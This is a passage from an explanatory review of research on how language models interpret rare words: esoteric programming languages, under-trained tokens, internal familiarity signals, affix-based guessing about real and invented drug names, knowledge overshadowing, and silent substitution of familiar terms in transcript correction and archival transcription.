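|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% | 6.3% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 70.0% | 2.5% |

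Python has 684,596 such projects, so the gap between Python and the esoteric languages may reflect rarity. But the esoteric languages are also hard by design, and rarity does not predict the results among them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst on Brainfuck, which has by far the most projects of the esoteric languages. The comparison with Python therefore cannot show how well models would handle a rare language that is easy to use, such as a company's in-house language.

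The strongest agents often avoided writing the rare language themselves. For Brainfuck, they wrote a Python program that generated the code. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both still solved far more than any model had in the first study, so running and correcting programs helped too. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code, which suggests that the benefit comes from working in a familiar language.

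Knowing about this method was not enough for weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of it, but solved 64 when given ready-made Python code for building Brainfuck programs. The code did not include solutions to the test problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, improved only from 4 to 7.

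## How a model interprets a word it has seldom seen

The tokeniser splits a rare term into pieces, and early layers of the model have to combine those pieces to recognise the term before later layers can recall facts about it. Any of these stages can fail, and the model may still produce a fluent answer.

### From pieces to a word

A tokeniser may not split a word into the parts a reader would recognise. "Unhappiness", for example, can become "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token starts with an embedding, a list of numbers the model learned for it in training. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, often about 30 in a model with 7 billion parameters. In each layer, a step called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately. Because information only moves forward through the text, a word's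 last token is the first place where the model can combine all the pieces.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether a word's last token comes to represent the whole word. They gave Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and an equal number of nonsense words made by shuffling those tokens. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish the real words from the nonsense words based on the last token's hidden state. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89% at layer 13. With the second-to-last token, it reached only 61%, so the difference between real and nonsense words appears mainly once the word is complete.

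Kaplan and colleagues also copied the hidden state of a word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. Llama 2 reproduced 64% of the multi-token words when the hidden state came from the best layers, and 77% when success from any layer counted. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the other 23% may be missing from the model's internal vocabulary. But the test is hard, because one hidden state has to contain enough information to spell the whole word. In ordinary use, the model can also use the earlier tokens.

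*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) shows that the surrounding sentence greatly helps a model reproduce names from news articles. Phi-2, a small open model, reproduced 64% of the names from the last token's hidden state alone and 93% when it also had the sentence. In the Pythia models, success without the sentence depended mainly on how often the name occurs in their training data, the Pile, rather than on how many tokens the name has.

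Phi-2's failures were often near misses. It gave Carlo Mazzone, an Italian football manager, for the Italian footballer Roberto Mancini, and Changsha for the Chinese city of Wenchang. It also gave "Yangon" for "Rangoon", which counted as an error although both names refer to the same city. So the hidden state for a less familiar name may record what kind of thing the name refers to, but not which one.

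Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how a model combines the pieces of a word. They artificially split words that have their own token and compared the resulting hidden state with the model's usual one for the word. Some splits worked and others failed. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

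The researchers then copied parts of the calculation from successful splits into failed ones. When two words differed only in their first piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. When they differed only in their second piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the feed-forward network's output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the second. All twelve models in the study did this within roughly the first third of their layers.

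The method compares each word with a single-token version of it, so it cannot cover words that always take several tokens. That excludes nearly all rare technical terms, and Busigin and Pinter do not establish whether models assemble them the same way.

### Under-trained tokens

Sometimes a rare word is a single token that hardly occurs in the training data. Developers usually build the tokeniser first, often from different text than they later use to train the model. A string can be common enough in the tokeniser's text to get its own token but hardly occur in the model's training text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. A token's embedding barely improves unless the token occurs in training, so the model never learns what such a token means.

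A model can try to interpret most rare terms by combining what it has learned about their pieces, but this does not work for an under-trained token, which has no smaller pieces.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens from a model's weights. In many models, the embedding of an unused token stays close to its small starting values or shrinks towards zero, so an unusually small embedding suggests that a token is under-trained. They then tested the 2% of tokens that looked most likely to be under-trained, using repetitive prompts that would make the model repeat almost any normal token. If the model gave a token a probability below 1%, they counted it as under-trained. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary met this criterion. In OLMo, the indicators based on the weights closely matched how often tokens appeared in the training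 data.

The main cause of under-trained tokens seems to be a mismatch between the text used to build the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use nearly the same tokeniser, built from the Pile. GPT-NeoX also trained on the Pile and had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while OLMo trained on other text and had 178.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example that a user could easily run into. A model described an icon library when they wrote "fort awesome" with a space, but a fort-building game when they wrote "fortawesome", which is a single token. They count a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its letters, which is a much broader definition than Land and Bartolo's. Under this definition, 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary is faulty. Models often miscount letters in ordinary words too, so most of these tokens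 are probably not under-trained.

Their repair leaves the model unchanged and replaces each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same string. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average. The models could usually process a string once it was split into better-trained tokens, so a rare string does not always benefit from having its own token.

### Signals for familiar names

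Once a model has assembled a name from its tokens, its hidden states contain information about whether the name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One signal was active almost only for known names, and another almost only for unknown ones. The second was also active for two made-up names, "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

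The researchers tested whether these signals affect answers by changing the hidden state x to

x + αd,

where d is the direction that corresponds to the signal and α sets the strength. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smallest Gemma model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. The same change made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The added vector was about twice as large as the hidden state itself, however, and the effects were weaker in the larger models.

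Researchers have also traced how facts about a name reach the answer. Early attention steps combine information from the name's tokens at the last one, and later steps move facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. A signal that marks the name as unknown weakens this later step. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B has single neurons that respond to one particular name. Suppressing such a neuron impaired recall of facts about that name, and activating one was often enough to produce them.

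A model's internal activity can distinguish a familiar name even when the model gets facts about that name wrong. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. Simple measures of internal activity separated the famous names almost perfectly from both the invented and the obscure ones, even in the smallest model. But the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest for only 19. Under more lenient marking, the figures were 6 and 33.

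The models also hardly ever used the signal to decline or qualify an answer. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, they refused twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged caution, but a model can say in one sentence that a name is unfamiliar.

The risk of a false answer probably also depends on the kind of fact. Li found that models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years, but to fewer than 1% of questions about capital cities. A model can easily produce a plausible year for an institution whose name it recognises.

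Some current models also claim to recognise people who do not exist. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14–20% of invented names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for about 5%. An internal signal for unfamiliar names therefore does not guarantee that a model will report that a name is unfamiliar.

### Real, half-invented and invented drug names

Drug names are a good test of how a model interprets a rare word, because many contain a clue to their meaning. The World Health Organization standardises endings that indicate a drug's class, such as -cillin for penicillin antibiotics. A model may therefore answer correctly about a rare drug without having learned anything about it.

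Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, set out to separate the two. Gallifant and colleagues had swapped whole drug names, but this study swaps parts of a name. The researchers started from the American Medical Association's list of drug-name affixes and made three names for each:

- a real drug, such as ampicillin
- a half-invented name with a made-up stem and the real affix, such as dimicillin
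- a fully invented name, such as dimiglimto

The made-up stems do not appear in Wikipedia or the Merriam-Webster dictionary, and the researchers searched Google to check that none of the half-invented names was a real drug.

The study tested ten models in two ways. In a multiple-choice task, each model had to say what the drug was, choosing from the class definition that fits the affix, two unrelated definitions, and "non-existent drug". In an open question, each model had to say whether the drug was effective for a condition that the real drug treats, and another model judged whether the answer treated the name as a real medicine.

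The models accepted half-invented names considerably more often than fully invented ones, so the affix alone affected their answers. The effect also appeared with names such as "tablecillin", whose stem is an everyday word. In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in larger models than in those with about 7 billion parameters. Two models with extra medical training, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, were the most likely to accept invented names in the open questions, and often accepted even those without a real affix. Prompting the models to reason first made them more cautious, but they also rejected a few more real drugs.

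Mo and colleagues are inconsistent about how dependable the effect is. They attached each affix to ten made-up stems, and they describe stable effects as few in the main text but widespread in an appendix. The strongest cases were mostly affixes for classes of cancer drugs that block a particular protein, and these affixes have very specific meanings.

### Measuring the effect of the affix

Tests with invented names can show that an affix influences a model, but not how much the model relies on the affix when the drug is real. To measure this reliance, Mo and colleagues replaced the stem, the affix or both in 653 real drug names. In the labels below, the first letter stands for the stem and the second for the affix, with R for real and N for invented. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

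| Version | Example | Probability of the right definition |
|---|---|---|
| RR | ampicillin | 0.9 |
| NR | dimicillin | 0.7 |
| RN | ampiglimto | 0.3 |
| NN | dimiglimto | 0.2 |

The total signal is the difference between the real name and the fully invented one, RR − NN, which is 0.7 here. Three scores divide it up:

affix score = (NR − NN) / (RR − NN) = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71

stem score = (RN − NN) / (RR − NN) = 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.14

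holistic score = (RR − NR − RN + NN) / (RR − NN) = 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.14

The holistic score measures the combined effect of the stem and affix beyond their separate effects. It should be high when a model has learned the drug's full name and low when either part alone would work nearly as well. The three scores add up to 1, apart from rounding. In this example the model relies mostly on the affix, and would probably give a similar answer for any name ending in -cillin.

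The researchers averaged the scores over ten invented versions of each drug. They classified a drug by its highest score if that score exceeded the next highest by at least 0.1, and as mixed otherwise. If the total signal was not reliably above 0.1, they recorded no signal. For the open questions, they used the probability of "yes" instead of the probability of the right definition.

### Results for 653 real drugs

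The calculation requires a model's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Mo and colleagues therefore applied it to three open models with 7 billion parameters: OLMo 3, Qwen2.5 and Meditron3, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra medical training. The table gives the number of drugs in each category, first for the multiple-choice task and then for the open questions.

| Main source of the signal | OLMo 3 | Qwen2.5 | Meditron3 |
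|---|---|---|---|
| Full name (holistic) | 115 / 172 | 157 / 187 | 152 / 97 |
| Affix | 120 / 80 | 206 / 110 | 204 / 39 |
| Stem | 11 / 34 | 9 / 60 | 9 / 23 |
| Mixed | 23 / 33 | 31 / 38 | 46 / 20 |
| No reliable signal | 384 / 334 | 250 / 258 | 242 / 474 |

OLMo 3 gave no reliable signal for 51–59% of the drugs and relied mainly on the affix for another 12–18%. Its developer, the research institute Ai2, concludes in *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) that the model knows less about drugs than it appears to. The multiple-choice results support this, since OLMo 3 chose the right definition 21% of the time for the drugs with no signal, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

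In the open questions, a signal can be missing because a model accepts real and invented names about equally often, which leaves little difference for the scores to measure. Meditron3 had no signal for 474 drugs, yet it treated 83% of them as real medicines and accepted invented names almost as readily. Accepting invented names is a serious fault, but it does not show whether the model has learned anything about the real drugs.

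Because OLMo 3's training text is public, the researchers could also compare the scores with how often each drug name occurs in it. Of the 653 drug names, 37 never occur and 28 occur at least a million times. The comparison uses rank correlations across individual drugs and excludes those that gave no signal.

| Score | Multiple choice (269 drugs) | Open questions (319 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Affix | −0.21 | −0.06 |
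| Stem | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| Holistic | 0.17 | 0.19 |

OLMo 3 relied somewhat more on the full name when a drug was more common. The affix mattered more for rarer drugs only in the multiple-choice task, since the correlation of −0.06 is not statistically significant. The correlations are all modest, and the strongest accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank. Excluding drugs with no signal may have weakened the correlations, because a model is less likely to have learned very rare names.

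Mo and colleagues found no significant correlation between how the tokeniser splits a name and the affix score in any of the three models. They measured both how closely each split matched an ideal one, which separates the stem from the affix, and the number of tokens. This fits the evidence that early layers reassemble words from awkward pieces. A model can apparently use "-cillin" even when the tokeniser splits it.

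### Where the affix takes effect

Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the affix influences the answer. They ran the model once with a half-invented name such as dimicillin and once with a fully invented one such as dimiglimto. They then copied a single hidden state from the first run into the second and measured how far the answer moved towards the one that fits the affix. The test used 168 sets of names, chosen so that all versions of a name had the same number of tokens.

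In OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5, copying had a strong effect at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the whole prompt in later layers. This suggests that the model first gathers, at the end of the name, the information from the affix and later uses it to choose an answer, much as Ferrando and colleagues found for facts about known names. Copying the effect of a real stem did much less.

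For drugs in the affix category, copying from the half-invented name had almost the same effect as copying from the real name. This is partly a result of how the category was defined, because the researchers put drugs in it when the affix accounted for most of the signal. They also found a single direction at layer 8 of OLMo 3 that could switch the answer. Pushing the hidden state one way along this direction changed the answer to "non-existent drug" in 84% of the cases where the model had strongly preferred the drug definition, and pushing it the other way produced the drug definition in 76% of the cases where the model had strongly preferred "non-existent drug". A random direction had almost no effect.

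In published versions of OLMo 3 from different points in its training, the model linked an affix to its drug class before it learned about particular drugs. A simple explanation is that the affix appears more often than any one drug name. If 30 drugs share an affix and each name occurs 1,000 times in the training data, the affix occurs 30,000 times. A model can therefore learn a common affix well even when the individual names are rare.

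All the internal tests used models with 7 billion parameters. Larger models can recall much rarer facts, so they may rely on the affix for fewer real drugs. But they also responded more strongly to the affixes of half-invented names in the multiple-choice task. It is hard to tell which tendency matters more without the larger models' probabilities or hidden states.

### Facts from the wrong drug

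An affix usually identifies a group of drugs, whose members can differ in important ways. Antazoline is an antihistamine, while naphazoline, which shares its affix, narrows blood vessels. When Mo and colleagues asked OLMo 3 whether antazoline is effective for allergic conjunctivitis, an eye allergy, the model described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels. It then recommended antihistamines instead, apparently without recognising that antazoline is one.

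Antazoline's affix score was 2.27 and its holistic score was −1.52. An affix score above 1 means that half-invented names with the same affix raised the probability of "yes" more than the real name did. The affix may not be the whole cause of the mistake, because some eye drops contain both drugs, so training text often mentions them together.

OLMo 3 made a similar error with seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, crediting it with breast cancer trial results that belong to other drugs ending in -ciclib. The researchers contrast these cases with minocycline and zolpidem, which had high holistic scores and which, in their judgment, the model described correctly. However, its answer about zolpidem mentions an extended-release version called "Zolpimistine", which does not appear to exist. These are selected examples, so they show how the error can happen but not how often.

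In a larger sample of 70 answers that treated invented drugs as real, 22 contained only claims that the researchers could trace to real drugs, 33 mixed such claims with made-up ones, and 15 contained only made-up claims. The models often treated the invented name as another name for an existing drug.

### Reasonable guesses and unmarked confidence

Guessing from an affix is often sensible. People also interpret unfamiliar words from their parts, and drug affixes exist partly to help doctors and pharmacists do so. A warning about penicillin allergy is appropriate for almost any drug ending in -cillin, even one approved after the model was trained. Ai2 says that relying on affixes is not necessarily a problem, but becomes a concern when a guess about the class replaces knowledge of the particular drug.

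Such guesses can work well. In the multiple-choice test, OLMo 3 chose the right definition for 74% of the drugs in the affix category and 76% of those in the holistic category. But the right answer in this test is always the definition that fits the affix, so the results cannot show where guessing from the affix would mislead. The tests with invented names have the opposite bias. They penalize the guess, although in ordinary use an unfamiliar name ending in -cillin is much more likely to be a new or misspelt drug than a fake one.

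The models seldom tell the user that they are guessing. Mo and colleagues asked them to explain their multiple-choice answers about 70 real drugs from the affix category and 70 half-invented versions. The table shows how often each model chose the definition that fits the affix, and how many of the explanations for those choices mentioned the affix.

| | Real name: definition chosen | Affix mentioned | Half-invented name: definition chosen | Affix mentioned |
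|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 56 | 3 | 26 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 51 | 3 | 41 | 8 |
| Meditron3 | 65 | 1 | 42 | 2 |

Only 7 of 172 explanations mentioned the affix when the names were real. With half-invented names, the affix was the only real clue, but only 22 of 109 explanations mentioned it. Mo and colleagues call such mentions rare. That is fair for Meditron3 but less so for OLMo 3, which mentioned the affix in nearly half of its explanations for half-invented names.

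Cautious wording was not a reliable warning either. The researchers counted how many of the open answers that treated the drug as real showed any uncertainty, including words such as "may" or "possibly". OLMo 3's answers showed uncertainty in 27% of cases for half-invented drugs and 28% for real ones. Meditron3's answers were cautious more often about real drugs (42%) than about half-invented ones (34%). Gemini 3 Flash was the strongest of the three models in this comparison, but only 1.8% of its answers that treated a half-invented drug as real showed uncertainty.

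## When a familiar term silently replaces an unfamiliar one

In silent substitution, a model gives an answer that fits a different, more familiar term, without indicating the change. For example, OLMo 3 answered a question about antazoline as if the drug were naphazoline, and nothing in the answer showed the switch.

A silent replacement differs from an ordinary wrong answer because it describes a different, familiar term. If a model invents an opening year for a small museum, the year may not match any other museum. A silent replacement also differs from an open correction because the user isn't told about the change. If a model responds "did you mean naphazoline?", it may have misinterpreted the question, but the user can see the mistake and reject it.

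### Reading, recalling and writing

A model can substitute one term for another at three points. One is when it reads the term, much as Phi-2 turned the Chinese city of Wenchang into Changsha. Everything it then writes may be correct about Changsha rather than Wenchang.

A model can also identify a rare term but recall facts that belong to a better-known one. Some models gave popular codes for the wrong biological concepts, which may be examples of this or just guesses.

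Finally, a model can replace an unfamiliar term with a familiar one as it writes. This is easiest to see when the model only has to copy or tidy a text, because the right term is already in the input.

An answer seldom shows whether the model misread the term or recalled the wrong facts. The difference matters because a definition in the prompt can correct a misreading but may not supply a fact the model never learned.

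### Knowledge overshadowing

The best-studied form concerns recall. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the term "knowledge overshadowing" for errors in which a common association displaces the rarer one requested in the prompt. When they asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. In Dolma, the model's training data, they counted 431 mentions of the more common combination and none of the one in the question. The count of zero is probably too low, since the model also named Fei-Fei Li, who is a woman and a leading AI scientist.

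A second paper describes the mechanism in terms of shared and distinguishing words. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, use the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with "Kim Jong Un". The error arises in four steps:

1. The training text has many sentences that connect fame and North Korea with its leader, and few about its singers.
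2. Prompts about the leader and prompts about a singer share most of their words. Only "singer" distinguishes this one.
3. The model should base its answer on the shared words and "singer" together. In overshadowing, its probabilities become nearly the same as if "singer" were missing.
4. The likeliest answer to the shared words alone is the leader's name, so the model gives that.

None of this requires a false sentence in the training text. The model combines pieces of true ones.

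Two ratios describe how unequal the competition is. If the training text contains m examples of the frequent association and n of the rarer one, the popularity ratio is

P = m / n.

The length ratio is

L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens.

The North Korea prompt has six shared tokens and one distinguishing token, so L = 7.

The error rate also needs a correction, because a model that has not learned the frequent association cannot wrongly repeat it. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how often the model gives the frequent answer to each prompt, then divide the rate for the rarer prompt, where that answer is wrong, by the rate for the prompt where it is right. If the two rates are 45% and 90%, the relative error rate R is 50%.

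"Singer" is a common word, and only its combination with "North Korea" is rare, so overshadowing in these studies is a problem of rare facts. When the distinguishing word is a rare technical term, the word itself is unfamiliar. This could make overshadowing worse, but neither paper tests it separately.

### The controlled experiments

The 2024 study controlled the popularity ratio by training existing models further on invented facts, such as where a fictitious event took place. The training set had 10, 25, 50 or 100 examples of the frequent association for each example of the rarer one. A further test used random sequences of tokens instead of sentences.

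| Task and model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of an event, Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Date of an event, Llama 2 7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Place of an event, GPT-J-6B | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Place of an event, Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Questions containing "not", Llama 2 7B | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
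| Random tokens, Llama 2 7B | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100% |

The error rate rose with the ratio in every row, and since the researchers set the ratio themselves, this is strong evidence of cause.

For the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random token sequences and varied the popularity ratio from 2:1 to 100:1. They found that the error rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio:

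R = α log(P / P₀),

where α is the slope and P₀ is the ratio at which the predicted rate reaches zero. They propose laws of the same form for the length ratio and for the size of the model.

The Llama 2 results on places can serve as a check. The error rate rises from 51.2% at 10:1 to 74.4% at 100:1, a slope of 23.2 percentage points per tenfold step. A line through those two results predicts 51.2 + 23.2 × log₁₀ 2.5 = 60.4% at 25:1, where the measured rate was 59.4%, and 67.4% at 50:1, where it was 67.8%. The fit is worse for GPT-J-6B on the same task, where a line through the end results misses the middle two by 7 and 9 percentage points.

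Zhang and colleagues also used the lines from random tokens to predict error rates on tasks in ordinary language, and their predictions were off by 8.0% on average. This is a relative error, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 50% would be about 46% or 54%.

The law cannot hold for all ratios, because the Llama 2 line reaches 100% at about 1,270:1. A well-known drug and an obscure relative can easily differ by more than that in ordinary text, and models do not always confuse such pairs. Ordinary text also gives a model many more ways to tell two things apart than a fixed sentence with one distinguishing word does. The experiments are good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the slopes do not apply to real technical terms.

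The claim that larger models overshadow more is less well supported. In the 2024 tests with random tokens, the average error rate in the Pythia family was 77.3% for the smallest model (160 million parameters), about 78% for the next three and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). At a ratio of 100:1, the largest model made slightly fewer errors than the smallest. Larger models also recall much rarer facts, which should make them more likely to produce the rarer association.

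The 2025 paper has only selected examples for stronger models. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive. When a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, the usual answer for a cat that was alive when the box closed. DeepSeek-V3 credited "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" to Kaplan instead of Yi Tay. Kaplan wrote a more famous paper on scaling laws. Both wrong answers would have been right for the familiar version of the question.

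### The pull of famous alternatives

If familiarity attracts errors, a model should do worse when the wrong options in a multiple-choice question are famous. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the three wrong options in each question, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Random wrong options | More popular than the right answer | Less popular than the right answer |
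|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |

The two stronger models scored 6 to 7 points lower when the wrong options were popular, while the two smaller ones scored no lower. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous option can be easy to rule out when it has little to do with the question. They put more weight on a strong correlation between choosing popular options and being wrong, but much of that correlation comes from the test's design, because when all three wrong options are more popular than the right one, every mistake is a popular choice.

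*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found the opposite pattern when models had to choose between two scientists. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous, measured by the length, page views and external links of the scientists' Wikipedia articles. A model may have learned enough about a famous person to detect that the description does not fit.

Fame alone is therefore not enough to make a model choose a wrong answer. The wrong answer probably also has to resemble the right one, as Kaplan's paper resembles Tay's. Both studies are only indirect evidence about silent substitution, because they supply the wrong answer, whereas a model answering an open question has to generate it.

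### Familiar sentence patterns

A model can also give a familiar answer because it recognizes the pattern of a question. *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an article by Zewe from MIT's news office, gives the example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the same grammar as "Where is Paris located?" A model may answer "France" to both.

The underlying study is Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They trained OLMo 2 models further on 21,606 statements that link two things, such as a place and its country. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They then changed the words, the pattern or both, and measured how often the model still gave the linked answer. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

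| Change to the wording | Pattern from the same kind of fact | Pattern from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

With antonyms, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", the model supplied the fact as often as before, even though the prompt was no longer a question about that fact, but with random words it mostly did not. Zewe overstates these results in writing that models often gave the usual answer even to complete nonsense. The first row may be the most important, because the model lost more than half its accuracy when a correct statement was in an unexpected pattern.

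Shaib and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the link between pattern and subject in the training set, since ordinary text uses many patterns for each kind of fact. They also tested finished models, including GPT-4o. Its accuracy at judging whether a message is positive or negative fell from 69% to 36% when the instruction followed a less suitable pattern. But they classed a pattern as suitable if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some of that gap comes from the selection. They call their GPT-4o results speculative because they do not know what it trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

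Questions about rare terms usually follow very common patterns, such as "What is X used for?" If a model recognises the pattern but only part of the term, it may produce an answer about something else, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Rare words overwritten in transcripts

Substitution in writing is easier to see in speech recognition, because researchers know which word the speaker said. Developers often use a language model to correct automatic transcripts, and the model sometimes changes words that were already right.

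Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 model to correct speech recognition transcripts. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, they report that it changed "teased" to "asked" in "cub bear teased his papa", which the speech recogniser had transcribed correctly. Forms of "ask" occurred 424 times in the model's correction training data, and forms of "tease" 7 times. They suggest that this imbalance may have caused the error, though one example cannot establish it.

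A common word can replace a rare one for the same reason that GPT-4 often decoded ciphers into ordinary but wrong sentences. Under Bayes' rule, an answer's probability depends on both how well it fits the evidence and how likely it was beforehand. *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, a 1997 thesis, applies the rule to speech recognition. If "asked" is 61 times more likely than "teased" beforehand, the sound has to fit "teased" more than 61 times better for "teased" to be chosen. A model that corrects the written transcript has only the transcribed word as evidence, not the sound, and it may give that word too little weight if it assigns a high probability to transcription errors.

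The damage this does varies with the material. On recordings similar to its training data, Hernandez and colleagues' model cut the share of wrong words from 15.6% to 4.7%. On TORGO, a separate set of recordings from people with speech disorders, it raised the share from 10.8% to 20.0%. When the prompt also included the recogniser's confidence in each word, the model did not change "teased", and the share of wrong words on TORGO was 10.6%.

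Overall error rates can hide the loss of rare words. In *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words*, Yamashita, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic speech made from Japanese medical case reports. A speech recogniser got 27.6% of the rare words right. After a Llama model corrected the transcripts using the recogniser's five best guesses, that fell to 20.8%, even though the overall share of wrong characters also fell, from 18.8% to 17.8%. Correction by ChatGPT-4o-mini raised rare-word accuracy slightly, to 30.5%. Training the models on sentences that contained the rare words raised it to about 85% for both. These scores do not show what replaced the missing rare words.

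*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) found that using DeepSeek v2 to correct Chinese speech transcripts without any checks lowered the share of nouns transcribed correctly from 79.3% to 55.1%. Wrongly replaced characters rose from 4.7% to 9.8%, but most of the new errors were inserted characters, which rose from 0.1% to 38.8%.

Correction can also restore unusual names. In all five collections tested in *RECOVER* (2026), GPT-4o raised the share of names and other key terms that were correct in the transcript, by 14.1 points in one collection and 5.1 points on medical speech. A model that knows a rare word may restore it where the recogniser missed it, and can only replace it with a familiar word where the recogniser got it right.

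### Unusual spellings and historical documents

Something similar happens when a model standardises informal spelling. Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MultiLexNorm++*, using social media posts from 17 datasets, most of them monolingual. The task is to replace non-standard words and leave the rest unchanged. The most common error was choosing the wrong replacement, and the second most common was over-normalisation, in which the model replaces a word that needed no change. Over-normalisation occurred even though a separate program first selected the words that seemed to need replacing. In Korean, all four language models made more wrong changes than right ones.

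Such changes matter more to historians, who often need a document exactly as it was written. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe 175 scanned pages from the archives of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. Their standard prompt told the models to preserve the spelling, but some corrected misspellings anyway, and did so inconsistently. Qwen 3.6, for example, corrected "avejas" but kept "permamentes".

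More seriously, models sometimes replaced the name of a person or country with a different one, usually where the scan was clearly legible. They usually replaced a person with another person and a country with another country, and the sentence remained fluent. In an archive that people use to investigate human rights abuses, a wrong name is a grave error, but it adds only a few characters to the error count. Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional program. Gardella and colleagues describe types of error without counting them, so their study does not show how often names changed or whether rarer names changed more.

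These pages are also too recent to show whether models modernise archaic words. Scholars sometimes want modernised spelling, and *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025) treats producing it as a task in its own right, noting that late medieval English had over 500 recorded forms of "through". Modernising is silent substitution only when a user who asked for the original spelling gets the modern one.

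### Why readers miss the error

A substituted answer is fluent and usually repeats the user's term, so it appears to be on topic. Its claims may also be true of the familiar term. Someone who checks whether eye drops can narrow blood vessels will find plenty of confirmation, because naphazoline drops do. To catch the mistake, readers have to check the claim against the exact term they asked about, and people who ask about a rare term often don't know enough to suspect a mistake.

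The wording gives little warning either, as the confident answers about half-invented drugs showed.

### Few direct measurements

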